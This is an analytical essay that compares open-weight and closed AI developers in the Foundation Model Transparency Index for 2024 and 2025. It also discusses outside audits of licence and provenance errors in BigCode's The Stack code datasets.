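BigCode released its model weights and ranked first in the 2024 index, but open weights were a poor predictor of how much else a developer disclosed. The lowest-ranked developer had also released its weights, while the second and third had not. BigCode stood out because it also published its training data. Outside researchers have since found errors in the licence labels on BigCode's datasets, which they could do only because the data was public.

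### Open and closed developers in 2024

Six of the 14 developers in the 2024 index had released the weights of their flagship model: BigCode, Adept, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. These open developers had a small lead over the closed ones. Bommasani and colleagues report that the median open developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one. The averages were closer, at 58.8 points for open developers and 57.3 for closed ones, and the open group's higher average depended on BigCode. Without BigCode, the open group would have averaged 53.6, though its median would still have been 4.5 points above the closed group's.

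Most of the lead came from the upstream indicators, where the median open developer scored three points more than the median closed developer. The medians were equal on the downstream indicators. Open developers were furthest ahead on data labour, training data and model access. Their lead on access is to be expected, since anyone who downloads a model's weights has full access to it.

Developers also differed far more on the upstream indicators, which cover how a model is built, than on the others. BigCode earned all 32 upstream points, while Adept earned one for Fuyu-8B, a downloadable model that takes text and images. On the remaining 68 indicators, BigCode scored 53 and Adept 32.

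Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs, which came second and third, did not release their weights to the public, although Aleph Alpha gave them to some customers. About half of each company's points came from new disclosures, compared with 12 of BigCode's 85. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 75 in 2024 with the same model, Jurassic-2, and published its first model card for it during the process. A closed developer can therefore raise its score substantially in a few months by publishing information it already has.

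BigCode's lead over the other developers was largest on training data. It was the only developer to score on who created the data, its copyright status, its licence status and the personal information in it. AI21 Labs answered the question about creators by describing internet users in general as mostly wealthy, younger and male, and got no point.

BigCode must also have earned the only points for giving outsiders access to the data. The 14 developers together earned 7% of the 28 points available on the two access indicators, which is two points. BigCode earned every upstream point, including these two.

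Open developers other than BigCode disclosed little more about data than closed developers did. Only BigCode and two closed developers, Aleph Alpha and IBM, earned at least six of the ten points for data.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the low scores on data access to legal risk, since a developer that publishes its data may face claims over copyrighted, private or illegal material. Aleph Alpha also gave a legal reason, saying that German copyright law requires it to delete training data after use.

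BigCode probably ran a smaller risk because it trained StarCoder on code that it believed to be under permissive licences. This is an inference, but it would help explain why a code model came first. A developer of a general chatbot, which usually trains on books, news and web pages, would then find it harder to do what BigCode did. Working on code can't be the whole explanation, though. *The Stack*, which introduced BigCode's dataset in 2022, pointed out that other groups had published the weights of their code models but not the training data.

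Closed developers scored higher on policies, risks and model-level mitigations. They led by two points on usage policy and by one on rules for the model's behaviour, though one or two developers account for these differences. They led on risks because several open developers had not described or demonstrated any. Open developers often lost the mitigation points only because they did not state that they had applied no mitigations, as happened to BigCode. But BigCode earned every point for risks and usage policy, so a developer can release its model's weights and still do well on both.

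### Who was missing from the comparison

Six open developers are too few for a general conclusion, and they were not a random sample. Excluding non-commercial developers probably lowered the average score for open developers, because the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, and EleutherAI, which makes Pythia, had both published detailed information about their data, tests and development process.

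The index team also did not approach companies whose leaders it had no contact with. Many of these were outside the West, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Both release their models' weights, and both scored poorly when the team assessed them a year later, so including them in 2024 might well have lowered the average. It's hard to say which omission mattered more.

### The 2025 index and later releases

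BigCode was not in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which covered 13 companies and again excluded developers that are not companies. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and nine were unchanged.

Many of the new standards were stricter. Previously, developers could get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even a very general one. Now they had to list the capabilities they had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. To get credit for a test that outsiders could reproduce, they had to publish its code and prompts. The average score was just under 41, and IBM had the highest, at 95. Because the questions differed, these scores don't show that IBM was more transparent than BigCode had been, or that companies in general had become less transparent.

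Comparing open and closed developers within the 2025 index is more useful. On average, the five open developers outscored the eight closed ones in all three groups of indicators. But among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, well below the average for all 13 companies. The table gives the five open developers' points on three upstream topics, along with those of Writer, a closed developer that came second overall.

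| Developer | Weights | Acquiring data (12 points) | Properties of the data (5 points) | Computing power (9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | Open | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Open | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer | Closed | 7 | 2 | 9 |

AI21 Labs explained in detail how it acquired its data but did not disclose the data's size or composition or let outsiders see it. Writer scored higher on data properties and computing power than any open developer except IBM.

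IBM and AI21 Labs were already among the top four in 2024, when neither had released the weights of its flagship model, so releasing them later can't explain their transparency. A more likely reason is that both sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build products on a model and so have more reason to ask how the developer made it. Both companies also wrote their own reports, whereas the index team compiled the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba. But Meta also wrote its own report and still scored poorly, so taking part did not guarantee a high score.

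In 2024 Mistral scored close to the average with an open model. In 2025 the team assessed it on a closed model, and it finished in the bottom three with no upstream points. But Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report, so its results don't show how much the closed model contributed to the drop.

An open developer has come first in all three editions of the index: Meta in 2023, BigCode in 2024 and IBM in 2025. In 2023, all three open developers finished in the top four of ten. The 2025 paper also states that the lowest scorer has always been a closed developer, but this is wrong for 2024, when Adept, an open developer, came last.

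In August 2026, Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, as described in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None included a detailed account of the training data (a "data recipe"), which Mozilla says the Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires. The OSI maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software.

Mozilla's exact standard is unclear, because the ten criteria it prints beside this finding come from the OSI's older definition of open-source software, and none mentions training data. The result is still fairly credible, since Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has no obvious reason to make open releases look worse.

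The finding matters because people now use open-weight models heavily. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models, had open weights. Some developers still release more than the weights. In his introduction to the report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released a model's weights, data and training code. A public consortium would not have been eligible for the index.

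### Outside audits of The Stack

Outsiders can test BigCode's licence labels for The Stack. One known source of error in such labels is copied code. A programmer might copy a file from a project under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, and put it in a new project labelled with the permissive MIT licence. Anyone who goes by the new project's licence will then mistake the file for permissively licensed code.

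Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, looked for such files in six public datasets. They collected code from up to 10,000 GitHub projects per programming language, all under strong copyleft licences (the GPL and the similar AGPL). They computed a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for every file and searched the datasets for exact matches.

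Of the 262.7 million files examined in The Stack v1, 16.1 million (6.1%) were exact copies of files in copyleft projects, and 2.1 million (0.8%) named a strong copyleft licence in the comments at the top of the file. Here "v1" covers version 1.2, the source of StarCoder's training data, and earlier versions. BigCode used only part of the collection for StarCoder, so these percentages may not hold for the model's training data.

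The 6.1% is not a count of licence violations, because an exact match doesn't show who copied from whom, and a copyleft project may legally include permissive code. The search also missed some copies, since even a change in indentation gives a file a new hash.

BigCode's filter probably helped, though less than one might expect. In GitHub-Code, a dataset that includes copyleft code, 6.6% of files named a strong copyleft licence, about eight times the share in The Stack. Yet exact copies made up 4.8% of GitHub-Code, a lower share than in The Stack. The filter seems to have kept out most files with a copyleft notice at the top but let through many copies without one.

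Katzy and colleagues also counted 5.1 million files in The Stack with other statements about ownership or copying. This number is less useful because one of their search phrases, "following conditions are met", appears in the BSD licence, which is permissive.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) tried to trace the origins of copied files in The Stack v2. That dataset was used to train StarCoder2, so their results don't apply directly to StarCoder. BigCode had also changed its rules by then to include code without any licence, which others have no permission to reuse by default.

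Jahanshahi and Mockus matched the dataset's files to World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. When a file appeared in more than one project, they found which project had added it first and compared that project with the one BigCode had listed as the source.

Of 582.9 million files, 90.3 million appeared in more than one project. For 60.9 million of these, BigCode had not listed the earliest project. The earliest project usually had the same type of licence as the listed one, but for 22.5 million files the type was different.

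| Licence listed in The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest project | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None | 10.3 million |
| None | Permissive | 9.3 million |
| None | Restrictive | 1.9 million |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.0 million |

The most serious cases are the 2.9 million files that came from projects with restrictive licences. Such files make up 0.5% of the dataset and 0.3% of a smaller version that BigCode filtered more heavily. These figures are also uncertain, because Jahanshahi and Mockus assumed that a project's licence applies to every file in it, which is not always true, and because the earliest public copy of a file may not be the original.

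Their 0.5% is much lower than the 6.1% that Katzy and colleagues found. One plausible explanation is that many of the exact matches were permissive files that copyleft projects had borrowed. But the two teams studied different versions of The Stack and counted different things, so comparing their figures can't confirm this.

Jahanshahi and Mockus also found that the smaller version of The Stack v2 contained 19,944 files with a publicly catalogued security flaw that programmers had later fixed. That is only about one file in 4,400, and they did not test whether training on such files makes a model write less secure code. Still, BigCode could have used many of the corrected versions, which were often available years before it released the dataset.

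Katzy and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which 81 of StarCoder's top 100 outputs were direct copies of code on GitHub. The figure covers only the 100 highest-ranked outputs, so it doesn't show how often StarCoder copies code overall. The same study found that code models most often memorise the licence information in a file, which is harmless to repeat in many cases. The result fits the warning in BigCode's model card. Neither licence audit checked how well BigCode had removed personal information.

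BigCode lost no points for the errors in the licence labels, because a developer meets the indicators on copyright and licences by stating the status of its data, whether or not the statement is accurate. BigCode therefore earned full points for data with a partly wrong account, even though Katzy and colleagues had presented their audit in April 2024, a month before Stanford published the transparency report.

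The audits also put BigCode at a disadvantage compared with developers that publish less. Katzy and colleagues identified 53 models trained on whole files of code. Developers trained 17 of them on their own unreleased datasets, and only five of the 14 named datasets behind the others were fully open. All six datasets the researchers could examine contained files from copyleft projects. The unreleased datasets probably do too, but nobody outside the companies can count those files.
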